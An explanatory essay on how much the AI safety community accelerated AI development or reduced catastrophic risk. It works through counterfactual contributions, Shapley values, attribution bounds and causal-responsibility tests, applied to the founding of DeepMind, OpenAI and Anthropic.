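# Who sped AI up and who made it safer: attributing AI acceleration and risk reduction among many actors

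## What is being attributed, and to whom?

Artificial intelligence advanced quickly after 2010 because many groups worked on it at once. Chipmakers built faster processors, technology firms and investors paid for them, academics developed methods, and a few companies trained the systems. Over the same years, a much smaller group warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some of its members also founded, funded or joined the companies that now lead the field. Attribution means estimating how much of the outcome is due to each contributor. The contributor considered here is the safety community, meaning the people and organisations whose stated main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

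AI may have arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, and it may be less dangerous than it otherwise would be. Writers disagree about the community's part in both outcomes.

### A short chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks |
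| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that outstrips human intelligence |
| 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the neural-network design behind later language models; researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish a method for training AI systems from human preferences |
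| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a large language model |
| 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Researchers and the heads of leading AI companies sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |

The 2017 preference method developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human preferences. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

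Organised worry about AI is older than any of these companies. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to July 2000, with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among its founders. Its official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it later turned to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-person chronology, recalls only about twenty people worried about AI in California's South Bay shortly before DeepMind's founding.

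### The dispute

One side holds that the people who warned about AI helped start the race to build it. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race than those who fear its result, and that without them there would probably be no race now. Much of Torres's evidence is biographical. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010, and afterwards Hassabis asked the investor Peter Thiel, who also co-founded the conference, for the money that got DeepMind started.

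Insiders have made similar claims. Habryka and Ben Pace, two writers on the forum LessWrong, said their circle had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 goes further, recounting how people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) helped all three companies advance in the name of safety.

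The other side largely accepts the biographical facts but disputes how much they matter. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one participant doubted that the acceleration had been large enough for avoiding it to gain much useful time. The participant thought a slower world would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them and less time to prepare usefully.

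A different charge goes by the same name. Marginal Revolution called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists of all, arguing that talk of extinction moves AI into the hands of the national security establishment, which will not slow it down. This is a prediction about policy after 2023, whereas Torres's claim is about the origin of companies such as DeepMind between 2010 and 2021, so evidence for one does not support the other. The same blog post adds that interest in safety depends on progress in AI, so some of the correlation between the two exists because progress causes worry.

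The biographical evidence places people at events but includes no comparison to show whether they made a difference. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* blames early members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for RLHF and for the discovery that language models improve predictably with size, but concedes that all this might have happened anyway. The quantity at issue is the community's counterfactual contribution, which is the result with the community present minus the result with it absent and everyone else reacting to its absence. When several contributors acted together, there are other ways to divide the result among them, some of which assign shares that add up to the whole.

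### Who counts as the safety community

Estimates of the community's influence differ partly because writers draw its boundary in different places. Three widths are in common use.

The narrow definition covers research and advocacy groups and their funders. The groups include MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the training programme MATS. The funders include Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the field.

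The middle width adds the AI companies' safety staff and those founders who cited catastrophic risk. For staff, many people in the field draw the line about here. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists Anthropic's safety teams among organisations that do safety work, along with the British government's AI institute and independent groups such as Apollo Research and METR. People also move between outside groups and the companies. The post describes how Gabriel Wu ran a student AI safety group at Harvard and then joined OpenAI's alignment staff.

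Under the wide definition, the community includes all of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from their products and sales teams to the engineers who keep the computers running.

The community's share of the credit for GPT-3 depends on which width is used. At the narrow width, its link to the model is thin, consisting of a grant Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017. At the middle width, the link is direct, because Dario Amodei, lead author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety problems, led the effort to scale up training for GPT-3, as *What just happened?* recounts. But GPT-3 descended from GPT-1, which the same post describes as mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, so the credit still has to be divided. At the wide width, the community built GPT-3 and gets all the credit.

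Readers have reason to be wary of that last result. If OpenAI is part of the safety community, then the community released ChatGPT, and "the safety community accelerated AI" is true almost by definition. Under the same definition, the community also gets credit for every safety measure that the three companies ever adopted. A writer can make the community's record look terrible by using the wide definition for harms and the narrow one for benefits, or splendid by doing the reverse.

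One participant in the Coefficient Giving discussion wrote that the three companies were, loosely speaking, products of the effort to recruit people to work on existential risk. This commenter thought the effort had probably done much more harm than good if the companies counted, but wasn't sure they should. Another replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of concern about AI. The reply is right that both should be counted the same way, but that doesn't settle which is larger, and the second commenter acknowledged that a negative total was "pretty plausible".

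Some arguments wrongly blur the line between AI safety and AI development, but the line is also blurred in the field itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay published before ChatGPT, compared AI safety to an imagined world in which oil companies and environmental activists are one happy community and attend the same parties. At the time, two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. The essay attributed this closeness to safety proponents having started the best AI companies, for reasons connected with safety.

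The definition above, based on stated main aim, includes the groups, their funders and the companies' safety staff, but excludes most of what the companies do. Founders are harder to place. Legg wrote in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", a year after he had helped to found a company to build it. Musk signed an open letter in early 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and about four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. Both men cited the risk, but that is weaker than making its reduction their main aim. Anthropic is a company that might meet the definition, since it presented itself from the start as the more safety-conscious company. Tallinn is hard to place even under a narrow definition, because he funded safety groups and also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. In cases like these, a claim about "the safety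 community" means little until we know how broadly it defines the term.

Effective altruism only partly overlaps with the AI safety field. The movement also pays for malaria nets and animal welfare work, and many people who work on AI safety don't belong to it.

### The two results and their units

Acceleration is the time by which a given AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have:

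acceleration = date without the community − date with the community

Acceleration is measured in weeks, months or years. If a chatbot as good as ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but would have appeared in November 2023 without the safety community, then the community accelerated that capability by twelve months. A negative figure would mean that the community delayed it. Any claim about acceleration has to specify the capability, because RLHF might have brought a usable chatbot forward by a year without changing when an AI that can do scientific research arrives.

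Risk reduction is a difference between two probabilities of catastrophe:

risk reduction = probability without the community − probability with the community

Risk reduction is measured in percentage points, which are easily confused with proportions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives as examples of small changes "reaching each point in our development one year earlier" and lowering extinction risk by 1 part in 1,000. That reduction is 0.1 percentage points as an absolute change, but 0.01 percentage points as a proportion of a 10% risk (the figure that Astral Codex Ten cites from Ord for AI). A claim about risk also needs a definition of catastrophe and a time frame.

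Estimates of risk reduction have to rely more on models and judgement than estimates of acceleration need to. The date a past capability arrived is on record, so estimating acceleration only requires guessing when it would otherwise have arrived. Estimating risk reduction requires guessing both the actual probability of a catastrophe and what it would otherwise have been, because nobody can look up the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened.

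Acceleration and risk can also move in opposite directions. Astral Codex Ten asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044, assuming that OpenAI would try whatever safety methods existed by then and Facebook would care less. Someone who prefers OpenAI accepts four years of acceleration in exchange for lower risk. The essay acknowledged that the dates were invented and that the answer might be different if they were 2030 and 2060, since thirty extra years could transform safety methods. The answer depends on how much each year of delay reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

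The two figures therefore do not simply offset each other, because the probability "with the community" already includes any danger added by AI's earlier arrival. A critic who subtracts something for acceleration from a complete estimate of risk reduction counts the same harm twice.

### A shift in date and a change in rate

"Sped up AI" can mean that every later milestone arrived earlier by the same amount, or that progress became faster. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes "advancements" from "speed-ups" as changes to humanity's whole future, and a similar distinction is useful for AI capabilities.

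If progress becomes permanently 25% faster, a milestone due in five years arrives one year early and one due in ten years arrives two years early, so the lead keeps growing. If the faster pace lasts only four years, those years hold five years' worth of progress, and everything after them arrives one year early. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes this second pattern as a burst of faster progress that brings everything forward by a year.

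A lead can also shrink through catch-up. Chips get cheaper and methods improve whether or not anyone is using them to build large language models, so a world that starts late can move faster once it starts. If catch-up closes half of a one-year lead, the acceleration is twelve months for an early capability and six months for a later one, and two writers who report those numbers do not contradict each other. Torres writes that without Yudkowsky's conference, DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did", which leaves room for both kinds of claim.

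Some safety researchers have used a related idea to defend work that advances AI. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the 2017 preference method, argued that more investment in language models now "will significantly slow down progress later", because it uses up easy gains that would otherwise accumulate and arrive all at once. In the terms above, a lower rate later would offset the earlier date. *What just happened?*, which quotes him, objects that in the most basic model of progress, earlier work lets people do more later, so its effects compound. It adds that safety researchers used this defence for investment, algorithms and public understanding of AI alike, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would keep limiting progress. This is a strong objection to using the defence for every input at once, but showing that the defence was wrong for a particular input would take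 evidence about what was limiting progress at the time.

### What the answer is for

People who ask how much the safety community contributed want the answer for different purposes, and each purpose calls for different evidence.

A donor choosing a grant, or an engineer considering a job at an AI company, needs to know what effect one more grant or one more employee would have under present conditions. Events in 2010 are relevant only if something like them could happen again. In the discussion of the Coefficient Giving post, a participant argued that any further acceleration from recruiting safety workers is likely to be much smaller than the past effect, because so much money and interest unconnected with catastrophic risk now flows into AI. A donor who accepts all of Torres's history could therefore still fund MATS.

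Learning from a record means judging whether people's methods of reasoning served them well, given what they could have known. *What just happened?* is mainly concerned with this, and does not claim to be confident that acceleration was bad for the world. It criticizes a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, which it calls "pessimization", and a community that failed to hold anyone to account for it. This criticism seems to require less precision about how many months or years AI timelines shifted, but it still requires knowing the direction of the effect. If alignment researchers neither changed timelines nor raised risks, they did not produce the opposite of what they wanted, however poor their arguments were. The post also asks readers to consider people's honesty about the record when deciding whom to work for and whom to fund, so its lessons also bear on the donor's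 and the engineer's choices.

Praise and blame depend on what people knew, what they intended, and what else they could have done, none of which appears in either formula. Torres reports that many of those involved believed someone would eventually build AGI and thought it had better be them. If that belief was sincere and reasonable, it may lessen their blame, but it doesn't change how much they accelerated AI. Torres is unmoved, and compares those who warned about AI and now advise governments to a person who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. The Salon article concludes that politicians should stop listening to them. To support that recommendation, Torres needs the further premise that people who misjudged the founding of AI companies will also misjudge how to regulate them, and the article offers little evidence for it.

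## How can one contributor's share of a joint result be calculated?

To divide credit for a joint result, we first need to know what each possible group of contributors would have achieved without the rest. Suppose three contributors make an AI capability arrive sooner: chipmakers (C), large technology firms (G), and AI labs with links to the safety community (S).

| Contributors present | Months by which the capability arrives earlier |
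|---|---|
| C, G and S | 66 |
| C and G | 60 |
| C and S | 48 |
| Any other group | 0 |

Chips have no effect here unless somebody trains models on them, and nobody can train models without chips. The table shows how many months earlier the capability arrives than it would have if none of the three had taken part. These numbers also account for how the others would react to a contributor's absence, so the 60 months for C and G include whatever the large firms would have done with researchers who had no safety-linked lab to join. In the formulas below, v(group) is the number of months in the table for that group.

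### Removing one contributor

In this notation, a contributor i has a counterfactual contribution of

v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Without the labs (S), the capability would have arrived 60 months early instead of 66, so S contributes 6 months. By the same subtraction, G contributes 66 − 48 = 18 months and C contributes 66 − 0 = 66 months. These contributions sum to 90 months, although the capability arrived only 66 months early.

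The arithmetic is correct, but each figure compares the actual world with a different alternative, so months that need both chips and a large firm count once for C and again for G. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a project that is worth 1 if everyone takes part and 0 otherwise. Each participant contributes 1, so their contributions add up to more than the project is worth.

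Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than the joint result. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) uses the example of calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If each would have invented it without the other, both have a counterfactual contribution of zero, so neither gets any credit.

The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the counterfactual measure and argues that the credits need not add up to the benefit. When two judges out of three vote for one side in a debate, the result depends on the winner and on each of those two judges. This is a fair defence of the measure as defined, but it would be a mistake to treat S's 6 months and C's 66 as shares of one total and conclude that the labs deserve 6/66, or 9%, of the credit.

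### Adding one more dollar

A single grant or hire changes a group only slightly. If x is the current amount of money or staff, then

effect of one more unit = result with x + 1 units − result with x units

Suppose spending x billion dollars brings a capability forward by 10√x months. The first $100 billion then buys 100 months, an average of one month per billion, but the next billion buys only about half a month. A donor who divided past results by past spending would overestimate the effect of a new gift by a factor of two.

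The return on each extra contribution can also jump suddenly. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators' common prediction, that the next dollar will do about as much as the last one, works for bednets but fails where benefits come in lumps. In their example, a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. The first worker adds nothing and the second makes the lift possible, though neither is the better worker. A farmer who judged by the first worker's output would never hire anyone. One of their historical cases is Chinese footbinding, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Judged by its latest results, a campaign against it would have looked useless until the tipping point.

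Founding a company may require a minimum sum, whereas each extra donation for bednets buys more nets. If DeepMind needed such a minimum to open, the cheque that reached it had a large effect, and nobody could infer that effect from what an extra dollar does for a company with thousands of staff.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects in a game with several players. To calculate it, imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever their arrival adds, and average over every order in which they could have arrived. For n contributors,

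Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where n! is the number of possible orders. Three contributors can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | C adds | G adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, G, S | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| C, S, G | 0 | 18 | 48 |
| G, C, S | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| G, S, C | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| S, C, G | 48 | 18 | 0 |
| S, G, C | 66 | 0 | 0 |
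| Average | 40 | 16 | 10 |

The averages sum to 66. S gets 10 months, compared with a counterfactual contribution of 6, because in one of the six orders the labs join after the chipmakers but before the large firms, and add 48 months. C drops from 66 months to 40 because the chipmakers need a partner and share the credit with it.

Shapley derived this formula from a few axioms, or conditions that he thought a division should meet. In plain words:

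- The shares add up to the total result (efficiency).
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares (symmetry).
- A contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing (null player).
- If a result is the sum of two separate results, a contributor's share of it is the sum of their shares of the two (linearity).

The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms, because its version of efficiency also covers contributors who add nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three. Counterfactual contributions violate the efficiency axiom, as in the earlier case of the 90 months.

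The Shapley value of a dollar also differs from the effect of one more dollar. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended the value to games with infinitely many players, each of whom has little effect individually. A dollar in a large industry is close to such a player. In the spending example, all dollars are interchangeable, so each billion gets an equal share of the 100 months, which is one month. The next billion would add half a month.

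### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Effective altruists usually judge an action by its counterfactual contribution. Sempere argued that they would do better to use Shapley values whenever several parties are involved. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can separately fund a $1,000 project worth 10. In the joint project each has a counterfactual contribution of 15, because neither gift achieves anything without the other. If both choose the project where their counterfactual contribution is larger, they produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to the better plan.

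He applied the same reasoning to harm. In his example, ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The full damage, 10 million units, occurs once the first copy is released. Each person's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units.

The usual reply predates Sempere's essay. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected what he called the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each participant in a joint act is responsible for a fraction of the outcome. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* retells his best-known counterexample. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers, including you, all join a mission. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. An equal share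 of the mission is 25 lives, so someone who maximises their share would save the fifty. If the other three are going on the mission regardless, fifty fewer people are saved as a result. Shapley values give the same equal shares, so a simple use of them leads to the same mistake. Alice would also make it if Bob had already paid for his half of the joint project.

Defenders of Shapley values answer that Bob's payment is then no longer a decision, so he should not be counted as a player. With only Alice left, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual contribution, and she completes the joint project. Defenders of counterfactuals adjust their calculation in a similar way. If each of the four rescuers could save fifty people alone and all are still deciding, each has to consider how the others would respond. When they do this properly, they should favour splitting up and saving two hundred.

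After these repairs, the two sides agree about most of the textbook cases but still disagree about how often other people's decisions can still change in practice. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post from the same forum discussions, argues that a large funder can seldom treat other funders as fixed, because they watch what it does and adjust their own giving the following year. This seems right for repeated grants, but it has little bearing on the founding of OpenAI in 2015, which was a one-time decision.

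### Credit for work that adds nothing

Suppose instead that G and S are perfect substitutes, so C with either or both of them gives 60 months. Removing S leaves the result at 60, so S's counterfactual contribution is 0. Its Shapley value is 10, because S adds 60 months in the one order out of six where it arrives after C and before G. G also gets 10, and C gets 40.

Before S existed, C and G would each have been credited with 30 months. Adding S leaves the total unchanged, but G loses 20 months of credit, and C and S gain 10 each. If running S costs money, someone who chose projects by their Shapley value would pay for work that makes no difference.

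People who choose actions by their Shapley value might even make things worse. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes a case in which a bystander pushes paramedics aside, performs CPR, and saves the patient but damages the patient's spine. Suppose the paramedics alone would achieve an outcome worth 100, and the outcome is worth 80 if the bystander performs CPR, whether or not the paramedics are there. The bystander adds 80 when arriving first and −20 when arriving second, so the bystander's Shapley value is the average, 30. The bystander should have acted on the counterfactual contribution, which is −20.

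A commenter on that post worked through another version of the example. Three teams can each try to solve a problem worth 8 to solve, at a cost of 2 per team and with an independent 50% chance of success. The expected net value is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three. Yet each of the three has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so if every team joins whenever its value is positive, all three join. Another reader, who had corrected the commenter's first calculation without changing the conclusion, replied that a positive value only shows that joining beats doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with their other options. The method still fails in this case, because the total would be higher if the third team did nothing.

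Shapley values also give credit to parties that did not act. In one of Sempere's cases, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. If it hadn't, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, which it could not have used for anything else. The foundation gets $750,000 of the credit, and the department, which spent nothing, gets $250,000. This split makes sense as what Hart calls an evaluation of prospects, since the department was a useful backup, but it is stranger as an account of what happened. Applied to AI, the method would give a share of the credit for GPT-3 to any firm that could have built the model but didn't.

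### Who counts as a contributor

If G and S are still substitutes but G is described as two interchangeable firms, either of which could do G's whole job, the list has four players, though the world is the same. S's Shapley value falls from 10 months to 5. The two firms get 5 each, so G's total stays at 10, and C gains the 5 months that S lost.

If G instead consists of two firms that can only do the job together, S's value rises to 15, C's falls to 35, and the two firms again get 5 each. S's value changes under both splits even though S did nothing different.

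Splitting can change the splitter's own total as well. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) considers a vote that needs 6 points to pass, with two voters who hold 5 points each. Each voter has half the power. If one of them splits into five voters with 1 point each, those five together have only a sixth of the power. Other splits increase the splitter's total. Suppose two suppliers could each do a whole job alone, so each gets a half share. If one registers under two names, and either name could do the job, each of the three names gets a third, so that supplier gets two thirds. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), a paper about paying people who supply training data, proves that no payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by registering several times.

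A writer listing contributors to AI progress can change their shares by splitting or grouping them, just as false names would, although nobody registers under false names to win this credit. Listing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic separately, but "large technology firms" as one contributor, splits S into three and keeps G as one. If all four could replace one another in the substitutes example, each would get 3 months. The three labs would have 9 months between them, three times G's share, whereas S and G had equal shares before the split.

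Sempere acknowledged that a contributor's share depends on how the other contributors are divided into players. In his hypothetical example, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at 40 cents each. Splitting the government into ten agencies, all of them necessary, cuts the charity's credit by four fifths, to about 45,000 vaccinations at $2.20 each. The charity is still far cheaper than the agencies, which spend around $17 per vaccination.

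Leaving a player off the list can matter even more than splitting one. In an example from the debate over Sempere's essay, a bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and takes the passengers to their destination. The Shapley value gives the driver half the credit for their safe arrival, and counterfactual contributions also give the driver as much credit as Superman. One proposed remedy is to count only people who share the goal, or whose decisions respond to one another's.

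In the original example, that remedy can raise the labs' share from 10 months to 27. If chipmakers would have built the same chips for other customers whatever the labs did, an analyst could treat chips as part of the background, leaving only G and S to share the 66 months. G adds 60 months when it arrives first and 18 when it arrives second, an average of 39. S adds 48 months when it arrives first and 6 when it arrives second, an average of 27.

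### Worlds that nobody observed

Three contributors can be present or absent in eight combinations, only one of which occurred. Calculating S's counterfactual contribution requires estimating the result of one other combination, in which only S is absent. Calculating Shapley values for all three contributors requires estimating the results of the other seven, and with ten contributors the number to estimate rises to 1,023.

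Some of these worlds are much harder to picture than others. In the original example, S's Shapley value works out as

[v(C, S) + 2 × (v(C, G, S) − v(C, G))] / 6 = (48 + 12) / 6 = 10

The 48 is the result in a world with chips and safety-linked labs but no large technology firms. Two historians could agree that AI would have arrived 6 months later without the labs and still disagree about this figure. If one of them puts it at 24 months instead of 48, S's value drops to 6, and if they put it at 0, S's value drops to 2. Applying this method to AI requires estimating how far DeepMind or OpenAI would have got without Google or Microsoft.

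Côté and Steuwer raise the same problem. They think the Shapley value is in principle the right tool for lumpy benefits, since it gives both people who lift the magma an equal share. But the farmer knows that lifting it takes two people, while a campaigner against an entrenched custom doesn't know how many families have to defect before the rest follow. Past cases may not help. Campaigners against footbinding had no earlier success to learn from, because only China practised it, and there has likewise been no earlier race to build AGI.

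### Several defensible ways to divide joint effects

Even perfect knowledge of what would happen in every possible world would not determine each contributor's share. *Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) assumes such knowledge and sets out four conditions for a reasonable division of an effect between two causes, such as giving no credit to a cause that could have no effect. A division that meets all four conditions must credit each cause with what it would produce alone, but may split whatever the two produce jointly in any proportion.

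Suppose again that chips are given, and that G and S would each have been there without the other. Alone, G brings the capability forward by 60 months and S by 48. Together they bring it forward by 66, so the joint effect is 66 − 60 − 48 = −42 months, which is the overlap between them. Subtracting the whole overlap from G's share leaves G with 18 months, and subtracting it from S's share leaves G with 60. S's share likewise ranges from 6 to 48. The lower ends of these ranges are the counterfactual contributions, and the midpoints are the Shapley values, 39 and 27. Weitze would report the ranges, which he calls attribution bounds, because the causal facts alone don't justify choosing the midpoint.

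The ranges were wide when he applied the method to an experiment on framing, but narrow in a trial of early-childhood programmes, whose design removed most joint effects. Some popular rules fail his conditions. Advertisers often credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even when an earlier one was entirely responsible. Someone who credited the whole chatbot boom to the company that released ChatGPT would be following the same rule.

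His framework also covers a cause that works by triggering another. According to Torres, the Singularity Summit led Hassabis to Thiel, whose money got DeepMind started. If Thiel would not otherwise have invested, the results are a joint effect of the conference and the investment, and a fair-minded historian could credit the conference with anything from none to all of them. Averaging with the Shapley value doesn't settle the conference's share, because there are two versions of it. One gives the whole indirect effect to the later cause, and the other splits it equally.

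### Which measure for which purpose

The donor and the engineer can base their decisions on the effect of one more dollar or person, provided that the estimate includes how others would respond. Weitze takes a similar view of decisions in general, arguing that people who can spell out their options should compare them directly and use attribution only to explain a system to others. Sempere describes a job worth 100 units for which an organisation has three equally good applicants, and calculates Shapley values of 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant. If one applicant turned the job down, another would take it and the total would stay the same, so the 8.33 doesn't help an applicant decide whether to accept. Funders who can plan together can choose the plan with the best total without knowing their individual shares.

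To learn from the record, we need the counterfactual contribution that people could have estimated when they acted. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* points out that there were three good Western covid vaccines by the end of 2020, so each looks nearly dispensable in hindsight. But if each team had started with an independent 50% chance of success, each also had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, which was ample reason to try. The same test can count against people. In the version with perfect substitutes, S turned out to accelerate nothing. But if its founders had seen an even chance that the large firms would stay out, they should have expected to bring the capability forward by 30 months, and their reasoning should be judged by that estimate.

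The Shapley value is useful for assigning praise and blame because its shares add up to the whole result. The ten people who released GPT-2 can't each blame the other nine and leave the damage assigned to nobody. The formula doesn't settle the moral question of whether someone is responsible if their absence would have changed nothing. A published share should also come with its list of players, because the share depends on who is included. In the original example, the labs get 15% of the credit (10 months of 66) if chipmakers are on the list and 41% (27 months of 66) if they are not.

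## Does "it would have happened anyway" remove responsibility?

According to Torres, many of the people who helped to start AI companies believed that someone would build AGI whatever they did. As a defence against blame, this belief is the first step of a three-step argument:

1. If I had not done it, someone else would have done much the same thing.
2. So my act made no difference.
3. So I am not to blame for the result.

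People need a defence only if the result was bad, so we assume for now that it is bad for AI to arrive sooner. Whether others would have sped AI up in the safety community's place is a separate, historical question.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using as his main example a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that another applicant would otherwise take the job. Glover observes that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer too, so if the argument excuses the scientist, it seems to excuse them as well. Few people would accept that conclusion, but it is hard to say which step in the argument is wrong.

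### When a substitute changes the result

If someone else would have done what an actor did, the actor made no difference only if the substitute would have produced the same result at the same time. Suppose a rival would have released a similar chatbot eight months after the first lab did. The first lab then didn't change whether such a chatbot exists, but it did make it arrive eight months sooner. The lab can reasonably answer "it would have happened anyway" when blamed for the existence of chatbots, but not when blamed for acceleration.

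The substitute might also have acted only because of the first actor. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss a case in which A drops a lighted cigarette near a forest and starts a fire. As the fire is about to go out, B pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. A is one of the causes if B acted only because he saw A's fire, but not if B would have started a fire anyway. A rival that trained a large model only after another lab had shown that large models work was not a substitute for that lab. Founders can therefore use the defence only if rivals would have gone ahead without their example.

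### Simultaneous causes and backups

Suppose a true substitute did exist and would have been just as quick. This could still happen in two quite different ways.

In symmetric overdetermination, two causes act together and either would have been enough, as when two neighbours see smoke and ring the fire brigade at the same moment. In preemption, one cause acts and a backup would have acted otherwise. For example, the second neighbour is about to ring, hears the first already on the phone to the fire brigade, and puts the phone down.

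A lab that moves first is a case of preemption. Its rivals may have had the staff, the chips and the intention to do the same, but customers used the first lab's model and investors reacted to it. Two labs that released equally good models in the same week would be a case of symmetric overdetermination.

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. In both stories about the fire engine, the engine would have come without the first neighbour's call, so by this test the call did not bring it. When the two neighbours ring together, the test implies that neither call brought the engine, although nothing else did. Because the test removes only one cause at a time, it can miss a cause when another would have produced the same result. *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft by Parfit (1988), quotes the legal philosophers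 H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless lawyers also ask which conditions were sufficient.

The legal scholar Richard Wright turned this idea into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in 1985. Something counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it. In the earlier example of perfect substitutes, chips and a training run by the safety-linked labs (S) are enough to bring the capability forward by 60 months, and chips alone are not. The labs' run is therefore a cause, even if the large firms (G) would have done the same. If G trained its own model at the same time, that run is also a cause. If G was only ready to train one, G was not a cause, because there was no run by G to include in any set.

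The test is harder to apply when the backup has already started. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's throw also seems like enough to break the bottle. Defenders of NESS reply that his rock never met an intact bottle, so the set of conditions that includes his throw was incomplete. Critics object that this reply assumes we already know which rock broke the bottle. For a historian of AI, the defenders' reply means tracing which model led to the later investment and imitation, as well as listing the labs that had a similar model in training.

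Passing the NESS test shows only that the second step confused causing a result with affecting whether it occurs. A lab can be a cause of a result that would have occurred without it. The test doesn't measure how large a cause the lab was, and a chipmaker, a lab and the local power station might all pass.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no answer with a number:

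degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the result depend on the actor. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k = 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so k = 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

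If S and one substitute act at the same time, the result depends on S only after we remove the substitute. That is one change, so S scores 1/2. With two substitutes S scores 1/3, and with nine it scores 1/10. More substitutes lower the score but never bring it to zero.

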